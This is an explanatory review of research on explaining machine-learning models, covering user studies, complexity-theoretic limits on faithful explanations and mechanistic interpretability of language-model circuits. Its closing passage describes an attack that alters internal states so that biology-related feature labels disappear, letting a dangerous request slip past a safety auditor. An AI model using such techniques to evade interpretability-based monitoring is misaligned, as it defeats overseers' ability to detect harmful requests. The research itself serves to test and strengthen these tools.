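Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood their models. They surveyed 168 people who worked in schools about the student models and 168 who worked in property about the housing models. Each person saw one complex system and one simple one, with a summary of each feature's overall importance. For the simple system, participants also saw the model itself, as a tree diagram or a formula. For the complex system, some also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to a particular prediction, and the rest saw only the summary. Participants then had to predict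 the system's output for a student or house and pick the feature that mattered most to the system overall.

On average, people did no better with the simple systems than with the complex ones on either task, and they found the simple ones more confusing. They did worst on the question about feature importance when they were shown the tree diagram. They tended to choose the feature at the top of the tree or one at the bottom, although the summary they had just seen gave the right answer. A feature that appears several times further down can do more of the sorting in total than the one at the top.

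These results do not show that people understood the complex model. A teacher may be able to guess which students a system will flag without knowing how it works. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants misread the second task as a question about one student or house, which lowered the scores. But these problems could arise with any of the systems, and people who saw an entire simple model still had no measurable advantage.

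A person could also trace every path through the tree correctly and still choose the wrong feature, because a feature's importance depends on how the tree sorts many cases. The mistake therefore suggests that people draw unsupported conclusions from the shape of a diagram. It is only weak evidence that they cannot use a tree to work out a single decision.

Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this second problem directly in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024). They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index to classify a person's risk of a disease as high or low. About half got a decision tree that used three features. The others got a logistic regression, which used seven features and converted their weighted sum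 into a probability.

Every participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a chart of overall feature importance, a counterfactual, and a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied. All four were faithful, so any misunderstanding came from how participants read them. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, and the explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For instance, the importance chart showed how much the model relied on each feature, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk. The correct answer to the statement that more insulin would raise the predicted risk was therefore "cannot infer".

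When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of answers were correct with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%. When the explanation did not give enough information, the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

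People rated the map and the importance chart as the easiest to understand, but they drew more unsupported conclusions from both than from the counterfactual. They also drew more unsupported conclusions from explanations of the tree than from explanations of the logistic regression, although they understood the stated facts about equally well. With the importance chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who noticed that information was missing. Understanding the stated facts did not make people better at noticing what was missing.

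The 50% score is the strongest evidence against the first premise. The models were small and complete, yet half the answers about information stated in them were wrong. Each participant judged only one statement about that information per explanation, and the statements differed, so the ranking of the four explanations is less certain than the general result.

### A risk score for child-welfare workers

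Professionals may also have difficulty with a simple kind of model. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Colorado who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Their county was introducing a model that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years and converts this into a score from 1 to 20. The model is a LASSO regression, a weighted sum that drops features of little use. Researchers usually call linear models like this interpretable.

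But the model's developers trained it on 461 features, and a team spends only five to ten minutes on each case. Even if the method dropped half of the features, a team that spent all ten minutes reading the rest would have less than three seconds for each. In practice, the workers received only the score. Zytek and colleagues identified four main obstacles to using it and built five displays to help. Interviews and a user study suggested that the most useful display was a list of how much each factor had raised or lowered a child's score.

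Such a list explains a model that, given its form, should not have needed an explanation. It probably suited the workers because they already discuss cases by weighing factors that increase the risk of abuse against factors that reduce it. But the list can help only if they know what each factor means. Zytek and colleagues' recommendations cover the choice of the model's features as well as the design of the display.

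### A narrower premise

The first premise holds in a narrower form. A system needs no separate explanation for a question if the person asking can answer it correctly from the system itself in the time available. An applicant can probably work out from the card why she scored 13, but not which line causes the most refusals. The studies of misreading suggest that she might choose the line with the largest number and feel sure of it. Even if its model is small, a lender therefore has to find out whether customers understand it by asking them questions and checking the answers.

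A lender that replaces a random forest with a scorecard, where the scorecard is accurate enough, still has a duty to explain its decisions, but the duty is much easier to meet. The lender can compute the explanation from the scorecard and its own loan records, and the explanation can be short without being false.

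## Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

A lender that cannot find an accurate enough scorecard will probably keep its forest. The second premise of the dilemma then matters, which is that a fully faithful explanation of a complex system is about as complex as the system. Rudin argues for this premise by saying that an explanation matching the model completely would equal the model, but does not define "complex" in that argument. Mathematicians have a definition that works equally well for trees, formulas and neural networks, and part of the premise can be proved with it.

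### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that computes it. A function is a rule that assigns an output to every input, so two systems that always give the same answers compute the same function, even if they work differently inside. A table of a million answers that alternate between yes and no has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because one line of code can produce it. A table of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that produces it can be much shorter than a list of the results.

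The choice of programming language matters little, since translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the function. A bigger difficulty is that no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Someone who finds a short program for a function knows that the function's complexity is at most the program's length, but usually cannot prove that no shorter program exists.

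Shrisha Rao applies this measure to explanations in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats an explanation as a second function *g* that approximates the model *f*, and defines the explanation error function as

ε_f(*k*) = the smallest error of any *g* with K(*g*) ≤ *k*.

Here K(*g*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the explanation, and *k* is the greatest complexity the reader can handle. Raising *k* cannot increase the error, because a higher limit still allows every explanation that met the lower one. A low K(*g*) does not guarantee an easy explanation, since a short program may be hard to read, but an explanation too long for anyone to read cannot be easy.

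Rao's complexity gap theorem states that any explanation significantly simpler than the model gives a different output from the model on at least one input. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the explanation *g* has a shorter program than the shortest program for the model *f*, and that both give the same output on every input. Then the program for *g* also computes *f*, but it is shorter than the shortest program for *f*, which is impossible.

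The theorem does little more than restate the definition. But it corrects Rudin's argument in one respect, because an exact explanation need only be as long as the shortest program with the same behaviour, which may be much shorter than the model. Vidal and colleagues computed a single tree for the FICO credit data that had fewer leaves than the forest it replaced, which shows that the two lengths can differ.

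Short exact explanations are rare. A lender that asks ten yes-or-no questions can receive 2^10 = 1,024 different sets of answers. It can approve or refuse each one, so there are 2^1024 possible ways of deciding. An exact explanation can be written as a program, which is a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2^501 strings of up to 500 bits (about 60 characters of text). Each program describes at most one way of deciding, so fewer than one in 2^523 (a 158-digit number) of the possible ways has an exact explanation that short.

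### How often the explanation is wrong

The theorem guarantees at least one disagreement but doesn't determine how many there are. Rao distinguishes worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input, from average error, which weights each disagreement by how common the input is. For a yes-or-no decision, an explanation that is wrong about one of the 1,024 sets of answers has the largest possible worst-case error, but its average error is only about 0.1% if all sets are equally common.

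Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, studied the same trade-off between length and error for strings of bits. A table of 1,024 yes-or-no answers is such a string. Their results imply that if a string of *n* bits has no pattern, a description that gets a share δ of them wrong needs about

*n*(1 − H(δ)) bits.

H is Shannon's entropy function, H(δ) = δ log(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log(1/(1 − δ)), with logarithms to base 2. It rises from 0 when no bits are wrong to 1 when half of them are. For a patternless table of 1,024 answers, the formula gives roughly these figures:

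| Longest description allowed | Smallest share of answers wrong |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 32% |
| 250 bits | 22% |
| 500 bits | 11% |
| 750 bits | 5% |

Rao is too pessimistic about such tables. According to one of the paper's theorems, an explanation of a random function is wrong at least 25% of the time unless it is almost as long as the whole table. But an explanation that lists the first 60% of the answers and gives "no" for the rest would be wrong only about 20% of the time. Rao's proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

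Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, for strings that do have a pattern, the curve of error against description length can take almost any shape. In one of their examples, the smallest possible error falls to a third as the description approaches 8% of the string's length, then drops abruptly to a sixth. So even a lender that knew exactly how complex its model was would not know how much accuracy a slightly longer explanation could add.

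They also describe an experiment in which researchers added random specks to a picture of a cross. A compression program needed about 3,100 bits to reproduce the speckled picture exactly. Its best description at about 250 bits matched the original clean cross except for three pixels, so most of the 3,100 bits described the specks. A short explanation of a model might likewise capture the main pattern and omit the quirks, but it would mislead an applicant whose refusal was one of those quirks.

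When a system has many possible inputs, the guaranteed error can be a tiny fraction of them. A simple explanation can be made exact by adding a list of exceptions, so the list must be at least about as long as the difference in complexity between the model and the explanation. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no verdict on black-and-white pictures of 1,000 pixels, so that naming one exception takes about 1,000 bits. If the model is 100 billion bits more complex than the explanation, the explanation must be wrong about at least roughly 100 million pictures. But there are about 10^301 possible pictures, so it could still be right about almost all of them.

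### Why trained models are not random tables

Rao estimates a neural network's Kolmogorov complexity from its number of weights, but this gives only an upper limit. A network with billions of weights that had learned only to copy its input would compute a function that one line of code can describe.

Developers also do not pick models at random from all possible functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, for which there are 2^128 possible functions. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded the function each network computed. They estimated each function's complexity by measuring how far its table of outputs would compress. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. They estimated that, even with settings that weakened this bias, the simplest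 functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

They then trained networks on half of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other half. When the correct answers followed a simple pattern, networks with a strong bias towards simplicity made far fewer mistakes than those with a weaker one. Functions picked at random from all those that fitted the training half did no better than chance on the test half. No method did well when the correct answers were very complex.

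A network that predicts new cases well is therefore probably much simpler than a random table of the same size. It may still be too complex to read, because a function far simpler than a random one could take a whole book to describe. These experiments also used tiny networks on artificial problems.

### How complex the task is

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four conditions cannot all hold together: a complex task, good performance, an explanation that people can understand, and complete faithfulness. The task's complexity has to be on the list because the other three conditions can hold together when the task is simple. For example, if the correct output were always a copy of the input, a few words would explain a perfect model exactly.

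Their proof uses length as a stand-in for whether people can understand an explanation. Leaving out some small terms, it rests on the inequality

(bits lost to poor prediction) + (length of the explanation) ≥ (complexity of the correct answer, given the input),

averaged over the cases that the system meets. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer work out the probability that the model gives to every possible answer. The computer can then use those probabilities to encode the correct answer, and the code is short if the model gave that answer a high probability. The explanation and the code together describe the correct answer, so they cannot be shorter than its shortest description.

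But the inequality requires long explanations only when the answers are long. One way to describe an answer is to write it out, so its complexity is never much greater than its length. For a loan decision, the right-hand side is about one bit, which puts no real limit on the explanation. For a one-page reply from a chat assistant, the inequality can require at most about a page of explanation. Only much longer outputs, such as large images, could require an explanation too long for a person to read.

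Suzuki and Wang also cannot calculate how complex real tasks are. They note that no text generator performed well enough before large language models, and they hypothesize that no short program will match these models.

### Smooth scores and small neighbourhoods

Many models produce a score, and similar applicants usually get similar scores. A function is Lipschitz continuous if, for some number *L*, moving the input by any distance changes the output by at most *L* times that distance.

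Rao shows how an explanation can use this. The method scales every feature to run from 0 to 1, divides the space of possible applicants into a grid of small boxes, and gives everyone in a box the score of the applicant at its centre. The length of the explanation depends mainly on the number of boxes. If *L* is 1 and the error must not exceed 0.05, a model with two features needs 225 boxes, while one with ten features needs about 10^15. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many boxes with two features and about a thousand times as many with ten.

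Rao concludes that the complexity of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. But the grid shows only that an explanation of this length is enough, and a shorter one might work. Rao also gives a lower bound, but it fails for a model that gives everyone the same score, since a single number explains that model exactly. Even if the lower bound held, it would grow only in proportion to the number of features. Ignoring constants, it comes to about 43 bits in the ten-feature example. Some smooth functions probably need enormous explanations, because there are so many smooth functions to tell apart, but this does not show that any particular lender's model is one of them.

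Real applicants also occupy only part of the grid. People with high incomes tend to have high credit limits, for example, so many combinations of features rarely occur. Rao shows that if data with 1,000 features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the formula falls from 1,000 to 10, as long as the explanation only has to be accurate for such data.

An explanation of one decision can ignore most of the grid. It has to match the model only for applicants near the one who asked, so the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate there as the best global one. Rao also states a theorem that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. The proof works if the neighbourhood is so small that one score is accurate enough for everyone in it. With *L* at 1 and a permitted error of 0.05, that means applicants within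 a distance of 0.05. The explanation then amounts to "people almost exactly like you get almost the same score", which does not help someone who wants to know what to change. In a larger neighbourhood, the explanation has to store a score for each small region, and the proof does not count the bits needed to store these scores.

### When accuracy does not need a longer explanation

Rao's grid needs more boxes every time the permitted error shrinks, but not every kind of explanation has to keep growing. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, considered how deep a decision tree must be to imitate a model that gives yes-or-no answers, if the tree can ask only questions of some simple kind. They proved that there are just three possibilities:

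- For some populations of cases, no tree gets beyond a certain accuracy.
- Trees can get as close to the model as anyone likes, but no formula gives a depth that is enough for every population.
- One fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy.

Suppose a lender plots each applicant's two scores on a chart and approves everyone inside a circle. A decision tree that can use only one of the scores will fail, because it cannot distinguish applicants who differ only in the other. A tree that can test which side of any straight line an applicant is on can get as close to the circle as anyone likes, but it will need more and more lines if applicants crowd around the edge. If nobody falls in a thin ring just outside the circle, a polygon with a fixed number of sides separates approved applicants from rejected ones perfectly.

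So when a model leaves a clear gap between the people it approves and the people it refuses, greater accuracy may not require a deeper tree. The fixed depth could still be far too great for a reader to follow, since a tree 20 questions deep can have about a million leaves. Bressan and colleagues also do not address how to find the tree.

### Explanations that do not replace the model

Rao and Bressan and colleagues treat an explanation as a substitute for the model that takes an input and produces an output. A person who wants to understand one decision may not need a substitute. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) is about certificates, sets of features whose values settle a decision whatever the values of the other features. "You have neither a steady job nor a home" was a certificate for the lender with four questions.

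A certificate is entirely true of the model, and its size has little to do with the model's Kolmogorov complexity. A large decision tree may have no short description, but the few answers on one applicant's path are enough to determine her result. Conversely, suppose a lender asks ten yes-or-no questions and approves anyone who answers "yes" to an odd number of them. The rule fits in one sentence, but a certificate must include all ten answers, because changing any one of them would reverse the decision.

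Certificates can be smaller if they are allowed to fail occasionally. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) describes an algorithm that, for most inputs, finds a set of features that determines the decision with high probability. The algorithm queries the model and doesn't need access to its internals. The guaranteed maximum size of this set depends on the permitted error and the average size of the model's certificates, but not on the total number of features. The guarantee assumes that every combination of features is equally common, which is rarely true of real applicants.

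Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, dropped that assumption. They trained a second model to estimate how common each combination of features is. For each decision, they searched for a small set of features that would be enough on its own to lead someone to expect the same result. Their classifiers were forests of decision trees, like the second lender's model. One test used 11 features from Adult, a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes.

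| Features in the explanation | Average chance of the same decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 4 | 99% |
| 4.3 on average | 100% |

Accepting a 5% chance of error more than halved the length of the explanation. The percentages are less impressive than they look, because most people in the dataset belong to the same income group, so a guess based on no features would often be right. They are also averages, and some explanations did much worse. Still, "95% of people with these two features get the same decision" can be completely true of a model, even though it is short and allows for exceptions.

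However, the percentage has to be right. Wang and colleagues also explained how a forest distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s, and compared their method with Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed after LIME. They set Anchors to find groups of pixels that would preserve the forest's decision at least 95% of the time. On realistic images, those groups preserved the decision 66% of the time on average. Explanations from Wang and colleagues' method preserved it 86% of the time at the same size, and 99% with ten pixels. Anchors had tested its explanations on altered copies of each image, which may look quite unlike real handwriting.

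### Lengthening an explanation until it is faithful

If premise 2 is right, more complex models should need more detailed explanations. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, tested this on symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of data. One copy of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, described each formula in words. A second copy was given only the description and tried to reconstruct the formula. The researchers compared the two formulas on 200 inputs and accepted the description if the largest difference was at most 2% of the data's standard deviation. Otherwise, the first copy wrote a more detailed description. The five levels of detail ranged from one sentence about the overall trend to an account of every term.

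Of 250 runs across five datasets, 84% produced a faithful description, and 57% of all runs did so at one of the two lowest levels of detail. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation in the level needed. On four of the five datasets, that level varied more between repeated attempts to explain the same formula than between different formulas.

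This is weak evidence against premise 2. The formulas had only 3 to 17 parts, and a correlation is harder to detect over such a narrow range. The hardest cases may also be missing, because the 16% of runs that failed never reached a level that worked. The dataset with the largest formulas had the lowest success rate, 62%, while every run succeeded on the dataset where the formula was just the product of two variables.

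The levels also describe what the researchers asked for, not how long the descriptions were. A description has to convey a formula's numbers to allow such a close reconstruction, so even a low-level description was presumably the formula put into words. No people read the descriptions, so the study tested whether the words contained the formula, not whether anyone would find them easier than the formula itself.

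### Whether regulators are asking for the impossible

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible explanation error at once. Rao argues that an unrestricted model can be more complex than any explanation people can understand, so the explanation must contain some error, and this error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity widens.

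The last step does not follow. Rao's lower limit on the error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which stays the same however wide the gap becomes. For a yes-or-no decision, the explanation must be wrong about at least one possible applicant. For a score that moves in steps of 0.01, it must be off by at least 0.01 somewhere. If the model is complex enough, a regulator's demand for readable explanations with no errors is therefore impossible to meet. Rao has not shown that it would still be impossible if the regulator allowed an error in one case in a thousand.

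The argument also works only if capable models have to be complex, and whether they do depends on the task. Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may contain such a contradiction, but the Act requires "sufficient transparency", which does not obviously rule out every error in an explanation.

Rao advises that a regulation should specify, for each purpose, which inputs an explanation has to cover, how much error it may contain and what form it may take. This advice does not rely on the impossibility claim. Suzuki and Wang similarly recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. For the second lender, a regulator could require that the features named in a refusal letter lead to refusal for at least 95% of the applicants who share them. Someone would have to check that figure on real applications, since the test of Anchors shows how far a method can fall short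 of its target.

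## The same trade-off inside language models

Many developers publish their language models' weights, which make up most of a network's parameters. This makes the models transparent but not understandable. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for explanations shorter than the full list of weights. They usually try to explain one behaviour at a time by finding its circuit, a small part of the network that they claim carries out that behaviour.

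Rao's complexity gap theorem concerns explanations of everything a model does, so it does not rule out a short explanation of part of the model's behavior, such as a circuit. Researchers need experiments to find out how short a circuit can be and whether it is true of the model.

### How researchers find a circuit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, the network has a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) read these lists and add to them. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLPs, which are layers of neurons, process each token's list separately.

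*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) treats a language model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. GPT-2 small, from 2019, has 2,041 edges, and the larger Qwen3-4B has 43,993. A researcher chooses a behaviour and writes pairs of prompts that have the same form but different right answers. For example, "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In the other prompt of the pair, the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", so the right answer is "John".

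The researcher then switches off an edge by replacing the signal it carries on the first prompt with the signal it carries on the second. If the model still answers "Mary", the behaviour probably did not need that edge. In symbols, the input to component *r* is

x_r = Σ [z_wr a_w + (1 − z_wr) ã_w],

summed over all earlier components *w*. Here a_w is what *w* contributes on the original prompt and ã_w is what it contributes on the altered one. The switch z_wr is 1 for an edge that the researcher keeps and 0 for an edge that the researcher replaces. The edges that remain are the circuit.

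Researchers score a circuit on its size and its faithfulness. Size is the number of edges in the circuit. Faithfulness is how well the model still performs the behaviour, or matches its original outputs, after researchers replace everything outside the circuit. This score measures only behavioural faithfulness, not whether the circuit takes the same steps as the whole model.

### Why specialists need small circuits

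A circuit with 13 edges has 2^13 = 8,192 subsets. A researcher can test them all to see whether a smaller circuit would do, and can test all 78 pairs of edges to see which ones depend on each other. A circuit with 400 edges has 2^400 subsets, a number with 121 digits, so experts can list its edges but cannot test every subset.

Senthil Kumar retrains the model so that the behaviour needs fewer edges. The method keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small set of trainable ones, called an adapter. A program removes the 30% of edges that seem to matter least, then trains the adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than five percentage points and the model's general ability to predict text stays within a set limit. Otherwise, it undoes the cut and tries a cut half as large.

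Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than the one the best existing method found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without retraining, the same search gave circuits 7.4 times larger, so most of the gain came from changing the model.

Nineteen of the new circuits were small enough to test every subset of their edges. Eleven of these could not be made any smaller, but one had 12 edges when 3 were enough. The smallest comparable circuit from an unmodified model had 68 edges, far too many for this test. Every circuit that went through the pair test, even some with only three edges, had edges whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects.

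These circuits describe the retrained models. In the median run, the circuit gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts. Earlier researchers had assigned roles to 26 attention heads that GPT-2 uses for prompts like the one about Mary and John, and only 17 of the condensed circuit's 24 heads were among them. Senthil Kumar therefore describes the circuit as a sufficient part of the known mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. Edge counts also leave out what happens inside each component, and a single edge can lead into an MLP with thousands of neurons.

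### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary "dense" network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained networks whose neurons have only a few connections each. This discourages a network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

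After every training step, their program sets all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. It starts with no limit on the number of nonzero weights, then gradually tightens the limit over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The models learned from Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, a second program learned an on-off switch for every "node", a single neuron or a single channel that a component reads or writes. It searched for settings that gave few errors with few nodes switched on, and froze each switched-off node at its average value over the training data. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

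An edge in these circuits is a single nonzero weight, so it hides much less than an edge in Senthil Kumar's graphs. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same procedure found in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Gao and colleagues traced one sparse model's prediction of the closing mark to a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges.

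1. The first MLP layer reads the opening mark and writes two numbers. A "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. A "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head multiplies a number from the current token, called the query, by a number from each earlier token, called the key. The larger the product, the more weight the earlier token gets. The query here is always positive and the key is the quote detector, so the opening mark gets most of the weight.
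3. The head copies the quote type from the opening mark to the current token.
4. A positive number makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single one more likely.

As an invented example, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of ten other tokens. Each token's attention weight is proportional to e raised to the product of the query and its key. This comes to e^5, or about 148, for the opening mark and 1 for each other token, so the opening mark gets 94% of the weight. If the quote type is +1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, the head copies +0.94, and the model closes the string with a double mark.

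To check the circuit, the researchers froze everything outside it, and the model still did the task. When they removed only the circuit, the model did much worse. But the circuit's four main components have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and this task uses just 9. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so the diagram explains what its parts do in this task, but not everything they do.

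A second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. One channel marks each opening bracket, and an attention head averages that channel over all the text so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict that the model would sometimes close a long nested list with too few brackets, because a long list dilutes the average. The complete sparse model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake. Correctly predicting an error on new inputs is better evidence than a high score on the original task.

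The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took roughly a day of one person's work. They chose the three tasks because their circuits looked simple, so a typical circuit would probably take longer.

### What the small circuits cost

Gao and colleagues compared models on capability, measured by how well they predict code, and interpretability, measured by average circuit size. For a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. This resembles a lender's choice of a points card over a forest of decision trees, which also simplifies the model itself. However, a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both measures, so a developer with more computing power can improve both.

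Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

Sparse models may also help explain dense ones, a use that would take less computing power. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small dense model, with "bridges" that translate the internal numbers of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's internal numbers for quote type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

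### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may matter in many others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to automate finding when each weight matters across all kinds of training text. Their program sets one weight to zero and collects the places where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those places and writes a short test for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

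The program then checks the test by restoring the weight only where the test applies, and separately only where it does not. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

Recovery is the share of the damage that the first restoration repairs, and inverse is the share that the second repairs. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, the description "always" would get a perfect score.

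In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a description that passed reliably on ten new samples of text. The figure was 9.6% for a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, and 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, but the stricter figures are safer because they exclude descriptions that passed by luck. Sparse training clearly helps, though most nonzero weights still have no reliable description. The descriptions also identify when a weight matters but don't explain what it computes.

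Some of the remaining weights may only need a richer vocabulary to describe them. For one weight in the circuit for closing strings, the best description that mentioned only the current token scored −0.98. When descriptions could also mention the previous eight tokens, the best one scored 0.83.

### Circuits that are small but wrong

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense models. But some of the circuits did not match what the models were doing. One task used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him" to match the first name. In the prompts used to find the circuit, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite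 of the second name's gender.

Drori then tried prompts with two names of the same gender. The full model still did well, scoring 81%, so it must have been using the first name. Drori had run the search 100 times, and 77 runs had found a circuit that passed the original test. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new prompts, so they were following the wrong rule, even though they were small and accurate on the original prompts.

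The search even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. Drori attributes this to the search method, not to sparse training. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to averages, so Gao and colleagues' circuits may be more faithful than Drori's.

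Even a score designed to measure faithfulness can rank the wrong circuit higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They gave each circuit a standard faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit's next-token probabilities match the full model's. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for one task, an acceptable answer. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the separate prompts.

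They ran four automatic search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. When they replaced outside signals with signals from other prompts, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs were misranked, depending on the method, but the preferred circuit was worse by only one or two percentage points on average. When they used zeros instead, the rate rose to between 38% and 44%, and for one method the preferred circuit was worse by almost 12 points on average.

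Some disagreement is expected because a tiny change in probability can flip a close answer, while a large change elsewhere may not change the answer. The small losses may therefore matter little in practice. The large losses under zero replacement are harder to dismiss and support Drori's suspicion of that method.

Geng and colleagues think the cause is "context distortion," in which the parts inside a circuit receive unusual inputs once everything around them has been replaced. They tested this on 100 misranked pairs by restoring some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result shows that context can cause misranking but not how often it is the main cause.

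### Replacement networks

Researchers often interpret a large model by training an interpretable surrogate for one part of it and studying that instead of the original components. A transcoder imitates an MLP layer, and a sparse autoencoder reproduces the residual stream. Both have a very large number of units, called features, but only a few are active at once. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. The labels help explain the original model only if the surrogate behaves like the part it replaces.

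Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to prove limits on the difference. For layer *k*, they call a transcoder TC δ-equivalent to the original MLP on a set of inputs H if

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H.

The left-hand side is the largest difference in any single output number. For a sparse autoencoder, the same condition compares each input with its reconstruction. The set H is meant to include the internal states that could result from rephrasing a sentence. Ladner and Althoff call a replacement faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but they don't give a specific value.

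The paper's one formal proposition is about an algorithm for checking this condition when H is a box, meaning that each input number can vary within its own range. The algorithm tries to verify that the difference is at most δ for every input in the box. It takes O(d_model² d_IRN) time and O(d_model d_IRN) memory, where d_model is the number of channels and d_IRN is the number of features. A successful check proves the limit, but the limit may still hold if the check fails, because the algorithm overestimates the possible differences. The proposition does not show that replacement networks must be unfaithful.

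The same calculation can prove that some features stay among the *K* most active. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than *K* others could overtake it anywhere in the box. If *s* features are certain to stay, the overlap between the old and new lists is at least *s*/(2*K* − *s*), where overlap means the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists.

In GPT-2, the proven limit on the difference grew in later layers. The largest differences the researchers could find by searching also grew, so the rising limit was not just a result of the algorithm's conservative estimates. When they retrained one sparse autoencoder with the proof in mind, the limit fell by about 90% and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. By these measures, the retrained autoencoder was both simpler and more faithful, so the original was well short of the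 best possible trade-off.

Yet only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20, which guarantees an overlap of just 5 to 8%, though the true overlap may be higher. Part of the change also comes from the language model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

Ladner and Althoff illustrate the risk with a request about how to "culture a sample" using laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features for "culture" concerned biology, and all four disappeared in their attack. A safety auditor who relied on the feature labels might miss a dangerous request. However, the attack searched internal states between those that real paraphrases produce, so there may be no actual sentence with this effect.

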